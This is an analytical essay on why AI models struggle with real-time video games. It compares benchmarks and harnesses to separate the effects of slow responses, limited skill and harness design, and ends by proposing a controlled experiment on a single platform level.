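Zhao and colleagues report that changing the harness alone raised one model's score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 from 40.68 to 100. Their harness, VISTA, stores every screen image and lets the model look at old ones again. Unlike action games, those puzzles don't change until the player acts. If the harness is also at fault in action games, the same models should play them much better once they can schedule presses far ahead, write code, or try again after losing.

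### Writing the whole run in advance

In SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues test the first of these directly by having models play in two ways. In online play, the model sees the current screen and chooses the next action or a short sequence, as in most other tests. In offline play, it edits a complete list of button presses between runs and never sees the screen.

On the first level of *SuperTux*, an online run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached the goal in 9,498 frames, roughly two and a half minutes. The researchers then gave eleven models 200 rounds of offline editing, once starting from nothing and once from the button presses of that online run. Starting from nothing, eight of the eleven found a working route, and their best runs took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames, or about half a minute. The table shows the two fastest of these models and the slowest.

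| Model | Starting from nothing | Starting from the online run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,844 frames | 9,428 frames |
| GLM 5.3 | 1,845 frames | 8,412 frames |
| GLM 5.2 | 2,405 frames | 8,887 frames |

GPT-5.6-sol, one of the eight, got through the level four to five times as fast when it could write the run in advance.

This comparison somewhat favors offline play, because the online figure comes from a single run while each offline figure is the best of up to 200 attempts. GPT-5.6-sol also reached the goal online, so the result shows a difference in speed more than in the ability to finish. It is also unclear how much slow answers hurt the online run. Fujinuma and colleagues write that the model chooses while the game runs, but in their formal definition the game advances only when an action arrives.

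The fastest run any model produced by starting from the online run took 8,412 frames, more than three times as many as the slowest run built from scratch. The researchers think that a model given a working run makes small improvements and keeps the slow route. But Gemini 3.7 Flash and two models called Inkling never reached the goal without a run to start from.

### Why replay makes jumping easy

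Offline play works because the game is deterministic: identical presses always have identical results. If *s*ₜ is the complete state of the game at frame *t* and *a*ₜ is the set of buttons held down, then

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Every run also starts from the same state, as if someone had just switched the console on. In an old console game, replaying the same button presses usually repeats even the "random" enemies, because the program's number generator controls them and also starts from the same state. A flying fish that no live player could foresee then jumps out on the same frame in every replay, as long as the earlier presses stay the same.

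Replay makes a long level much easier to finish. The player from the earlier example clears each pit 53% of the time and, playing live, gets past twenty pits in a row about three times in a million. If the same player can keep every press that worked and change only the one that failed, each pit causes a little less than one failed run on average, and the player finishes the level in about 19 runs. That is well within 200 rounds, even though the player's timing hasn't improved.

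A model working this way has to remember which presses work, guess why a run failed, and pick a sensible change, which is a lot like debugging a program.

Human hobbyists use the same method to make tool-assisted speedruns (TAS), choosing the button presses frame by frame and then replaying them. In *TAS*, OscillatingOcelots reports spending about 80 hours on a *SuperTux* run that beat the live-play record by 47.2 seconds. Nobody treats such a run as evidence of quick reflexes, and speedrunners list it separately from live records.

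Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that the number of runs a model is allowed affects the result more than the choice of model does. In the standard test, the model gets one run per round. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, a Game Boy platform game, the only model that started from nothing stopped improving at 3,599 frames, about a minute of play. The researchers then let GLM 5.2 start from a person's run and test up to 200 versions in every round. Within 100 rounds it came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds. This budget allows up to 20,000 runs of the level, and the researchers label the number of runs as unlimited in their graphs.

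Models improve much less on runs that experts have already polished. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol a 2003 tool-assisted run of the whole of *Super Mario Bros.*, which takes 18,834 frames. After 200 rounds, the model had saved three frames. In a second experiment, merging two excellent runs produced a run 26 frames shorter than the faster one.

### Programs that play between calls

A fixed list of button presses is useless if the game never repeats itself exactly. Zhao and colleagues wanted a harness that works in a running game without special access to it. Their harness, AutoPILOT, extends VISTA mainly by letting one call to the model produce many actions instead of one.

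At each call, the model sees a screenshot, the game clock and how much of its budget is left. It doesn't get the positions of objects. It can then do one of three things:

- send a single action, such as holding a key for a moment;
- send a macro, a list of up to 200 actions that the harness carries out in order without looking at the screen;
- write a controller, a short Python program that reads the screen and chooses actions itself for up to two minutes.

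The model writes nothing while a macro or controller is running. It regains control when the program finishes or requests help, two minutes pass, the game stops to offer a choice, or most of the screen changes and stays changed, which usually means the game has moved somewhere new. The model then gets a new screenshot and decides what to do next. If the character dies, the game restarts at once. A macro stops by default, but a controller can keep playing in the new attempt.

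In a recorded game of *Praxis Fighter X*, in which the player steers a spaceship through enemy fire, GPT-6.1 Sol began with a macro, and the ship was destroyed after 14 seconds. The model lost twice more while working on a better approach. It then wrote a controller that found the ship by its blue hull and the bullets by their magenta colour, moved away from any bullet that came close, and fired the whole time. The controller took over at 44 seconds and won at 1 minute 26 seconds, after only six calls to the model. With VISTA, the model had to think for seconds before each move, and enemies often destroyed the ship while it thought.

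A controller is still slow for a platform game. Each step takes about 0.4 seconds, half for the action and half for reading the next screen. That is 24 frames, longer than the 16-frame window of the running jump described earlier. A controller that waited to see the character inside the window before jumping would miss it about a third of the time. It has to measure the distance and schedule the press, as a slow model would, but from a picture that is a fraction of a second old rather than six seconds old.

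### What AutoPILOT changed

To test the harness, Zhao and colleagues built AFK-Bench (short for "away from keyboard"). It has 120 browser games in three groups of 40, sorted by what happens if the player does nothing for a minute. In hostile games, the player gets hurt or loses. In benign games, things keep moving but the player loses only time. Turn-based games don't change until the player acts.

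The model has to win within 100 calls, 2,000 seconds of game time and 2,000 actions, and it can restart after losing as often as those limits allow. The table shows the share of games won in real time. Every row except the first uses GPT-6.1 Sol. Codex is OpenAI's standard harness, with nothing added except a way to see the screen and send one action.

| Harness | Hostile | Benign | Turn-based | All games |
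|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 10.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Codex | 17.5% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 38.9% |
| VISTA | 16.7% | 37.5% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| AutoPILOT | 62.5% | 60.0% | 83.3% | 68.6% |
| AutoPILOT without controllers | 50.8% | 60.0% | 83.3% | 64.7% |
| AutoPILOT without macros | 62.5% | 61.7% | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| AutoPILOT without either | 22.5% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 45.8% |

Changing the harness nearly doubled the success rate overall and almost quadrupled it in the hostile games, which is the best evidence that the usual connection holds models back. In 360 matched pairs of games, AutoPILOT alone won 111 and VISTA alone won two. The other five models tested with both harnesses also did better with AutoPILOT. VISTA's visual memory, which is valuable in puzzles that wait for the player's move, gave it no advantage over Codex here.

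Part of AutoPILOT's lead over VISTA comes from the limit on calls. VISTA uses one call per action, and 208 of its 222 failures came when it had no calls left. In an average game it took 78 actions, while AutoPILOT took 681 with 43 calls. When the researchers gave VISTA 300 calls, its success rate rose from 37.5% to 55.0%, and from 17.5% to 37.5% in the hostile games. With the usual 100 calls, AutoPILOT still did better in the same games, at 69.2%, and 65.0% in the hostile ones. It also led by 73.1% to 56.1% when the game paused for each call, so late actions can't explain that lead.

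AutoPILOT's instructions also contain extra tips and a running count of the budget. These additions probably explain why it beat VISTA even without macros and controllers. In the hostile games, though, macros and controllers account for 17 of the 19 extra wins in the run where the researchers compared all three versions.

The most surprising result comes from a test in which the model looked at screenshots while writing a program, but the program had to run without reading the screen. This version won 78 of the 120 games, compared with 83 for the full harness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scheduling a long series of actions, and much less from reacting to what appears on the screen. This fits the argument about planners and reflexes very well, and it is also a reason not to assume that programs written by the model have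 solved the problem of seeing and dodging hazards.

Results improved less on platform games than on the hostile games. The benign group contains 29 platform games, each attempted three times by each harness. VISTA won 37 of its 87 attempts (42.5%) and AutoPILOT won 54 (62.1%). Neither harness ever won *Mr. Platformer*, *Give Up* or *Celeste Classic*, which requires a long series of precise jumps. Standing still does no harm in any of the 29 games, so they are easier for a slow player than *Super Mario Bros.*, where enemies keep walking.

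A harness can make a move impossible. AutoPILOT lets the model hold at most two keys at once, but a full-speed jump in *Super Mario Bros.* requires three (direction, run and jump).

### Gemini and a map of *Pokémon Blue*

The best-known success of a tailored harness is Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion of *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy adventure in which the player collects creatures and makes them fight. Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, streamed the attempt online. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. Zhang kept changing the harness during that run. In a second run, he left the harness unchanged, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours.

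Zhang describes the harness in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). It drew a grid over each screenshot and read the player's position, the state of the team and details of the map from the game's memory. It also built a text map of everywhere Gemini had been. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the first one's recent play and suggested what to do next, using only the model's existing knowledge of the game. VideoGameBench bans overlays and tools of this kind.

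Two more copies of Gemini handled difficult places, one by planning routes and the other by solving puzzles in which the player pushes boulders around a cave. Neither had a search program. In Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the route planner imagines running a path-finding method and then checks the path against the map. The boulder helper's prompt explained how the boulders move and what a solution should look like. So the model did the reasoning, but a person had noticed which puzzles were causing trouble and written a special prompt for them.

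Zhang says he gave only one specific hint in the first run, that the player had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He gave no help in the second run.

The text given to the model mattered far more than the images. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model struggled to use the raw screen and played about as well when Zhang removed all images for part of the game. The run showed impressive planning over hundreds of hours, but it isn't evidence that the model could see the game. Similarly, *is gemini now better than claude at pokemon* points out that Gemini looked far ahead of Anthropic's Claude, with about 68,000 actions against 215,000, but both models read the screen badly and Gemini's harness gave it much better text. *Research Notes*, which covers runs of three models on *Pokémon Red*, also found that results depended heavily on the tools.

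It isn't clear whether the emulator stopped while Gemini was thinking. Zhang says only that the program pressed a button, waited for the game to update and took another screenshot. But it hardly matters in *Pokémon Blue*, which has no timed jumps. Fights wait for the player's command, and a character who stands still on the map is almost always safe.

Newer models need less of this help. Claude has since finished *Pokémon Red* after more than a year of attempts, which *on getting unstuck* attributes partly to better tools and partly to better models. In the online part of SpeedrunBench, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first major goal of *Pokémon Blue* from screenshots. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest of the three but needed about four times as many frames as the human record.

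### Astra and a frozen *Portal*

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens pairs of linked doorways to get through a series of rooms. *Portal* is much closer to a platform game than *Pokémon* is, because the player has to jump, fall through doorways at speed, ride moving platforms and get past gun turrets.

An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up the run. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the harness gave the model screenshots and its character's position. A modified tool called SourcePauseTool froze the game while Astra was thinking, then let it run while the sequence of inputs Astra sent was carried out. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* adds that the model had no walkthrough or scripted help.

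The run took 3,336 calls to these tools over about 24 hours, and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's normal prices. With the pauses cut out, the video lasts about two hours. If it shows all the play, the game ran for an average of about two seconds per call. A turret can do a lot of damage in two seconds, so Astra still had to plan its movements well. But it chose every press while the game was paused, so it never had to react in real time.

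The *Portal* harness provided much less help than the *Pokémon* one. It had no text map and no helper for particular puzzles, and Astra had to understand the rooms from pictures. The run is therefore good evidence that a strong recent model can get through a game with real physics when it can take its time and schedule its inputs. But it is only one run of a famous game, and CozyBlaze asks people not to treat it as a benchmark, as Zhang does with his *Pokémon* runs.

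*ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Astra played on a private server without seeing the screen. It used the server's network messages and files of game data, and cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes.

### How much of the playing the harness does

The obvious objection is that a harness can do part of the playing. The model doesn't need to find the character if the harness reads the character's position from the game's memory, or to remember where it has been if the harness draws the map. With enough such additions, almost any model could finish almost any game, and the result would mostly reflect the harness builder's skill.

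Defenders of harnesses reply that no model can play without one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that a model with fixed parameters can't carry out commands or keep track of a task over many steps by itself. Even in the strictest test, someone has to choose how many past frames to include and how long a button press lasts, and a bad choice can make a capable model look helpless. Zhang defends his text map similarly, saying that people build a map in their heads as they play and that models can't yet do this on their own.

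I think the defenders are right that a neutral harness doesn't exist, but it doesn't follow that all harnesses are equally fair.

 

It matters whether the help is specific to one game. Gemini's boulder helper is useful for one kind of puzzle in *Pokémon*. AutoPILOT gives the same general instructions for all 120 games in AFK-Bench. On GameWorld's 34 browser games, none of which are in AFK-Bench, it completed 80.0% of the tasks in real time, while VISTA completed 42.9%.

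It also matters who writes the controller. In AutoPILOT, the model writes the controllers during the game, working from screenshots, so it deserves much more credit for a win than it would if a programmer had supplied them. A win by a controller shows that the model can work out how a game behaves and automate it. But someone can write a strong chess program and still play chess poorly, and the win doesn't show whether the model could watch a moving platform and jump at the right moment, because the controller handles the timing.

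### Retries as practice

Retries raise a different problem because later attempts benefit from earlier failures. A model that restarts after losing is still playing zero-shot in the usual sense, but with enough retries its play starts to look like practice.

AutoPILOT depends heavily on restarts. In the hostile games, Zhao and colleagues found that it won only 11.7% of the time without losing first (14 of 120 games), compared with 8.3% for VISTA (10 of 120). With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% of the time and VISTA 15.8%. Across all the games, a typical failed attempt lasted about as long with AutoPILOT (51 seconds) as with VISTA (49 seconds), so AutoPILOT's programs weren't much better at keeping a character alive when things went badly. Their great advantage was that each attempt used two calls to the model instead of eight, which left plenty of budget for another try.

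People learn in a similar way. Hardly anyone finishes a hard platform game without dying, and 20 failed attempts of 51 seconds add up to only 17 minutes. In the *Super Mario Land* run, by contrast, GLM 5.2 played the equivalent of more than 200 hours on a single level if it used its whole budget of 20,000 runs at about 40 seconds each.

The results of this practice also differ in how well they transfer. A list of presses is useless on the next level, and moving one enemy a few pixels could ruin it on the same level. A controller that finds bullets by their colour might at least still work against a new pattern of bullets. Neither has yet given models much success in a new game with hazards, and Zhao and colleagues list winning an unfamiliar real-time game at the first attempt as an open problem.

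## How much of the failure disappears when the game waits

If the models fail because they answer slowly, they should play well when the game waits for them. If they fail because they lack skill, waiting should change little. If they fail because the harness is bad, pausing the game should help, but so should scheduling button presses in advance.

VideoGameBench's paused version couldn't show how much pausing helps, because the 2025 models it tested barely got through the first minute of *Kirby* with or without it. The models of late 2026 play paused games well enough that their scores drop a lot when the games keep moving. In *The World Won't Wait*, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the faster model Jev when the games waited, but averaged only 1.51 points to Jev's 13.51 when they ran in real time.

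### A hundred minigames in two versions

Aggarwal and Welleck built the most careful comparison. They had coding agents write 100 small games in which the player must respond to things that move or change. In *Rotating On-Screen Keyboard*, for example, the player enters a code by clicking keys that keep rotating in three dimensions. Other agents checked each game for ways around the time pressure, such as a brake that halts the moving parts or a repeating motion that lets a player work out the timing in advance. The coding agents then fixed the flaws the checkers found.

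This makes the games harder for slow players than many platform games, where platforms often move on a regular cycle, so a slow player can plan the jump in advance.

Each game also has a version that needs no quick response but has the same goal, controls and difficulty. In this version, the keys of the rotating keyboard stay still. In *Parallel Grillmaster*, food stops cooking when it is perfectly cooked. In *Clockwork Clutch Safe*, where the player lines up moving gears, each stage holds until the player operates a clutch. The table gives pass rates at the highest difficulty. "Extra high" and "low" refer to reasoning effort.

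| Model | Real-time version | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna (extra high) | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

Astra and Opus fail most of the real-time games but pass most of the versions that wait for the player. The two Qwen models fail nearly everything in both versions, so their results are almost no help in judging the effect of speed.

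The counterparts remove more than time pressure. Aggarwal and Welleck had agents label the abilities each game requires, including temporal reasoning, which covers interpreting motion, order and duration. The agents gave this label to all 100 real-time games but only 82 of the counterparts. The three games described above are among the 18 that lose it, and the keyboard game's counterpart also no longer requires understanding 3D space. A model that couldn't predict where a turning key would be might therefore fail the real-time version and pass the counterpart, however fast it was.

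Even if Astra passed all 18 of those counterparts only because it no longer had to predict anything, that would account for just 18 of the 57 points it gained. The figure could be larger if some of the other 82 counterparts also require less prediction than the originals, which a yes-or-no label wouldn't show.

### Slowing the clock

Slowing the clock avoids the problem, because the game stays the same and the keys keep turning. Aggarwal and Welleck slowed the real-time games by a factor of up to 64 while Astra answered at its usual speed. They note that agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the table also shows how far the game advances during a ten-second answer.

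| Clock | Game time in ten seconds | Astra, low | Astra, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 s | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 s | | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 0 s | 58% | 75% |

The pass rate rises most between 4 and 16 times slower, where the delay in game time falls from a few seconds to about half a second. At 64 times slower, the delay is shorter than a person's reaction time, and Astra passes 57% of the games. One of the two researchers played 20 of the games at normal speed, without having seen them before, and passed nine (45%). With only 20 games, that figure could easily be off by ten points or more, but it suggests that Astra plays about as well as a person when their delays are similar. This is the best evidence so far that the strongest models fail mainly because they are too slow.

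Extra reasoning also helps much only when there is time for it. It raised Astra's score by one point at normal speed, 15 points at the slowest speed and 17 in paused mode.

The last step, from 57% to 75%, is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks remain difficult as long as the game keeps changing at all, but their paused mode also changes what the model sees. In real time and on the slowed clocks, the model receives one screenshot after each answer. In paused mode, the game runs for 0.08 to 0.8 seconds and stops again, and the model receives three to six frames from that window. The model can therefore see motion directly, and it makes a new decision after every window.

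Luna's results suggest that this matters. Pausing raised its pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on counterparts that still require temporal reasoning but no quick response. On counterparts that don't require temporal reasoning, the rise from 45.2% to 52.7% could be due to chance. The extra frames probably matter less when the game runs 64 times slower, because two screenshots taken ten seconds apart are already close together in game time.

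Pausing also leaves many failures that have nothing to do with time. Across all difficulty levels, Luna passed only 29.8% of the real-time games in paused mode. Its pass rate fell from 55.6% on games that the agents had labelled as requiring one ability to 23.2% on those requiring all four. Simpler controls raised its overall paused pass rate to 33.2%. In another test, Aggarwal and Welleck gave Luna written rules for games whose rules players normally have to discover. Its real-time pass rate rose from 11.3% to 16.2%, so some of its failures came from not understanding the game.

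### Web pages and games on three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* has 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. The model might have to win a live auction before bidding closes, or steer a moving snake to five apples. It receives at most one screenshot per second of game time, and a list of the clickable items on the screen, which makes aiming easier.

Six models played in paused mode, on the ordinary clock and on the token clock, which advances the game by one second for every 64 tokens. The table shows success rates at low reasoning effort.

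| Model | Paused | Token clock | Ordinary clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The four ordinary models lost between 26 and 44 points when the clock ran, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only six points on the token clock, so most of its loss probably came from the network, the servers and the time it took to read each screenshot. Kimi K3 lost 36 points on the token clock because it writes long answers. When the researchers counted one second for every 128 tokens instead of every 64, its score recovered to 58%.

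GPT-Realtime-2, which is built to respond quickly, scored the same with and without the pause. This fits the view that a model can fail mainly because it lacks skill.

With high reasoning effort, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 70% in paused mode, but on the ordinary clock Opus 5 fell to 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24%. These totals combine two very different kinds of task, web tasks and games. Of the 12 models tested on the ordinary clock, GPT-6 Astra did best on the web tasks, with 52.2%. People scored only 7.3% on them because they needed time to learn unfamiliar rules. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

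The researchers had GPT-6 Astra read the record of each failed attempt on the ordinary clock and choose one main cause for the failure. It labelled 2,326 failures.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Thinking for too long | 19.0% |
| Acting when it should wait, or the reverse | 13.0% |
| Missing a change on the screen | 9.0% |
| Running out of time or stopping early, no clearer cause | 20.6% |
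| Clicking or typing wrongly | 15.8% |
| Misreading the task or the picture, or faulty logic | 22.6% |

In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost its turn because it spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and free road to the right, chose to wait for a second, and crashed. It would have crashed even if it had made the same decision faster. Three models whose reasoning effort can't be adjusted almost never failed by thinking too long, but mistakes about whether to act or wait made up 26.1% of their failures, twice the overall share.

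The labels probably understate how many failures slowness causes. Only 19.0% of failures are labeled as thinking for too long, and some of the attempts that ran out of time did so because of slow servers. Yet pausing the game recovered 56 of the 86 points Opus 5 was missing at high effort. The labels also cover other models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the paused runs show directly what happens when the clock stops, which can't be learned from assigning one cause to each failure.

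### When real-time scores go up

Pausing the game also changes how long a model gets to play, which can hide the harm slow answers do. *GameWorld* shows how large this effect can be. Its 34 browser games include eight platform games, one of them a copy of *Super Mario Bros.*, and each game has five tasks. In the standard test, the game pauses during each call to the model, and the model gets 100 actions. Some models pressed keys and moved the mouse, while others chose named actions such as "jump", which the harness turned into key presses. The table gives average progress towards each task's goal in paused mode.

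| Player | Arcade | Platform | Puzzle | Runner | Simulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (named actions) | 26.3% | 41.2% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 21.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (named actions) | 29.3% | 36.7% | 56.2% | 52.6% | 16.9% | 40.6% |
| Seed-1.8 (keys and mouse) | 31.1% | 40.3% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 11.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (named actions) | 28.3% | 37.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 16.6% | 39.3% |
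| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (keys and mouse) | 31.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 52.4% | 3.8% | 31.1% |
| Human novice | 55.5% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| Practised human | 73.9% | 88.0% | 77.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 82.6% |

These models date from early 2026 or before. In puzzles, the best of them came within seven points of the novice. In platform games, the gap was 24 points even with the game paused, and no model finished more than 25% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the novice and 85% for the practised player. The human scores are rough because each comes from one person, but slow answers can't explain the gap in platform games.

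*GameWorld* describes four kinds of failure: misreading the screen, mistiming an action, breaking the rules about which actions are allowed, and forgetting earlier events. It gives examples rather than counts for most of them. Illegal actions were rare, at 0.8% on average. Timing was a weakness even when the game waited for the model. The models did poorly in a group of simple games such as *Stack*, where the player only has to drop a moving block at the right moment. In *Flappy Bird*, successive screenshots looked almost identical even though the right action switched between flapping and waiting.

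The researchers then ran two Qwen models in real time, and both scored higher, whether they used keys and mouse or named actions. With keys and mouse, the larger model's success rate rose from 13.8% to 17.1% and its progress from 30.4% to 33.2%. All four gains in progress were at least about twice the usual variation between repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The extra playing time that *GameWorld* warns about is a likelier explanation. In paused mode, each action lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions cover at most 50 seconds of play. In real time, the larger model took 6.2 seconds per action, so 100 actions cover over ten minutes. The harness also restarts the game after a loss and keeps the best progress. A model can therefore make worse decisions in real time and still score higher, because the game has run for at least 12 times as long.

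Pausing can also seem to help more than it does. *LiveCraft* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in open worlds that keep running. Pausing cut average deaths per run from between 2.9 and 27.0 to about one or fewer, mostly because the paused runs covered much less game time. Claude Opus 5.5's deaths per hour of game time fell from 8.2 to 3.6, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 7.4 to 6.9. No agent playing from screenshots finished a stage at any speed.

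A stronger model can lose more on *GameWorld* when the game doesn't wait. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol with the VISTA harness succeeded 84.1% of the time in paused mode and 42.9% in real time. The paused figure is above the practised human's 77.1%, though the two come from different set-ups. With AutoPILOT, the same model scored only 2.9 points lower in real time than in paused mode.

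### A shooter and a falling floor

*OmniGameArena* keeps the length of an episode steadier by counting each model's thinking time on the game's clock. It compares this with an ordinary pause for four models in three games. In *MonsterShoot*, the player finds and shoots enemies. In *LastStand*, the player scores by surviving on a floor whose tiles turn red and fall away. In *SoloCraft*, the player collects and delivers goods before time runs out. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell shows the paused score followed by the score with thinking time counted.

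| Model | *MonsterShoot* | *LastStand* | *SoloCraft* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.464 → 0.056 | 0.416 → 0.324 | 0.252 → 0.052 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.362 → 0.180 | 0.147 → 0.248 | 0.228 → 0.080 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.326 → 0.138 | 0.148 → 0.253 | 0.084 → 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.166 → 0.116 | 0.144 → 0.154 | 0.124 → 0.072 |

GPT-5.5 was the best shooter when the game paused for each answer and the worst when the game kept running. It took about 16 seconds per answer, which was too long to keep an enemy in its sights, while the other models took four to seven.

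In *LastStand*, two models seemed to do better with the delay. Each score averages only five episodes, so the gains may be luck, but they are plausible because the safest policy is to stand still on a tile until it turns red, and a slow model stands still most of the time anyway. When Claude Opus 4.6 practised the game and wrote advice for itself, the best version of that advice began from "absolute stillness", and the model's paused score rose by 0.641.

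*SoloCraft* helps separate the two effects of delay, older pictures and fewer actions. GPT-5.5 made 43 actions per episode in paused mode and only eight with the delay, but it earned about the same score per action (0.0059 and 0.0065), so its decisions were as good as before. The goods stay put while the model thinks, like a pit in a platform game, so an old picture does little harm. In *MonsterShoot*, the old picture does harm in addition to the loss of actions.

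The benchmark also has a side-scrolling platform game, *ObstacleRun2D*, which the researchers didn't test with the delay. In paused mode, GPT-5.5 covered 47% of the course on average, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 34%, and no other model covered more than 28%. Newer models have replaced these, but in the first half of 2026, pausing the game was not enough to get them through a simple platform course.

### Dividing up the missing points

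GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the real-time minigames and 66% of the counterparts in which the game waits. Waiting therefore removed 57 of the 91 percentage points of failure and left 34. On the simplest reading, slowness accounts for 63% of the failure and something else accounts for the other 37%.

Part of that reading is sound. Astra can do what most of these games ask once they stop requiring a quick response, so a general lack of skill can't explain the 57 points. And the clock can't be the only obstacle behind the other 34, because those failures remain without it. (These are net figures. With 100 games, chance could also move a score such as 66% by about five points in either direction.)

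How much of the failure disappears depends on the remedy. The slowest clock raised Astra's score by 48 points, and the pause raised it by 66. Letting Astra write and run programs during play, with the clock at full speed, raised its score by 22 points, from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, its program found each moving key and clicked it within 0.2 seconds. Together with the 57 points from the counterparts, these gains add up to more than the 91 points Astra had left to gain, so several remedies must be fixing the same failures. When a program lets Astra pass a game, its failure without one can correctly be described as a failure of speed or of the harness.

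The order of the remedies matters too. Suppose that passing a game takes two things: the model has to choose well, with probability *q*, and the choice has to be still good when it takes effect, with probability *s*. If the two are independent, then

pass rate = *q* × *s*.

If the counterparts remove only the second requirement, *q* is 0.66 and *s* is 0.09/0.66, or about 0.14. There are then two ways to divide the missing points.

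| Order of repair | Points from speed | Points from skill |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first, then skill | 57 | 34 |
| Skill first, then speed | 86 | 5 |

Perfect skill alone would raise Astra from 9% to only 14%, because most of its good choices would still arrive too late. With the delay removed, the same improvement would add 34 points. Skill therefore accounts for either 5 points or 34, depending on whether the delay has already been fixed, and neither figure is more correct. The real games won't follow this formula exactly, but the same ambiguity arises whenever success requires both a good choice and good timing, as a timed jump does.

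The share of the failure caused by slowness also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 95 points short and recovered 52 in the counterparts. Luna fell 99 points short and recovered 16, and Qwen3.8-27B recovered one. As models become more skilful, slowness accounts for more of the remaining failure, even if they take just as long to answer. This helps explain why delay did so much harm in ROAR and so little to the weaker models in S1Arena-MM.

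### An experiment on one platform level

A better test would keep the model and the level the same and separately vary the delay, how the model sees the game and how it acts. *LiveCraft* comes close by examining the clock, the observation and the action as three possible bottlenecks, but it uses a large open world, where a failed stage can have many causes. Results from a short platform level would be much easier to interpret. The level would need only four obstacles: a pit, a platform that moves on a regular cycle, a walking enemy and a flying fish that appears at random.

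| What changes | Settings |
|---|---|
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0, 0.25, 1 or 6 seconds |
| What the model receives | one screenshot; five screenshots a tenth of a second apart; exact positions and speeds as text |
| What the model can send | one short press; a timed sequence; a program that reads the screen and acts |

This gives 36 combinations. The harness would freeze the game during every call, so the model's real speed wouldn't matter, and then deliver each action after the chosen delay. It should also request a new decision every quarter of a second of game time, even while earlier actions are pending. Otherwise a longer delay would mean fewer decisions as well as older pictures, as it did in ROAR's delay test. The harness would also need to give the model the length of the delay and a list of its pending actions.

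Each attempt should start just before a single obstacle and end when the character gets past it or fails. This keeps the playing time nearly equal in all conditions and prevents an early miss from hiding how the model handles obstacles later in a level. With 100 attempts at each obstacle in every combination, the standard error of each success rate would be at most five percentage points.

A scripted player that knows the exact state of the game should face the same delays and action limits as the model. Its score is the best any player could achieve under those conditions. With a one-second delay, for instance, no player can dodge a fish that crosses half the screen in 0.9 seconds, so a model's failure to dodge it is not evidence about its skill.

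The three explanations predict different results. If the model is only too slow, it should come close to the scripted player at zero delay, even with screenshots and simple presses. If it can't see well, it should do badly at zero delay until it receives exact positions and speeds. If it still does badly with that information, it is failing to predict the movement or to choose the right press. If the harness is at fault, a model with a six-second delay should clear the pit and the regular platform when it can send timed sequences, but not when it can send only single presses.

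The combinations matter as much as the separate effects. Running the clock hurts performance by very different amounts with VISTA and with AutoPILOT, which suggests as much. But those two harnesses also give the model different instructions, whereas in the proposed experiment only the form of the action would change.

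## How far a game score can be trusted

Most published game scores come from far fewer than 100 attempts, sometimes only one. With so few attempts, chance can affect a score as much as the model's skill does, and so can the scoring rules and the wording of the prompt. The Mario scores in *lmgame-Bench* are the easiest to check, because the paper reports how much the runs varied.

### Three runs of *Super Mario Bros.*

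With the fuller harness, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 in Mario, more than twice the 987 scored by pressing random buttons. But its three runs had a standard deviation of 1,778. Two runs of about 1,100 and one of about 4,180, for example, would give that average and standard deviation.

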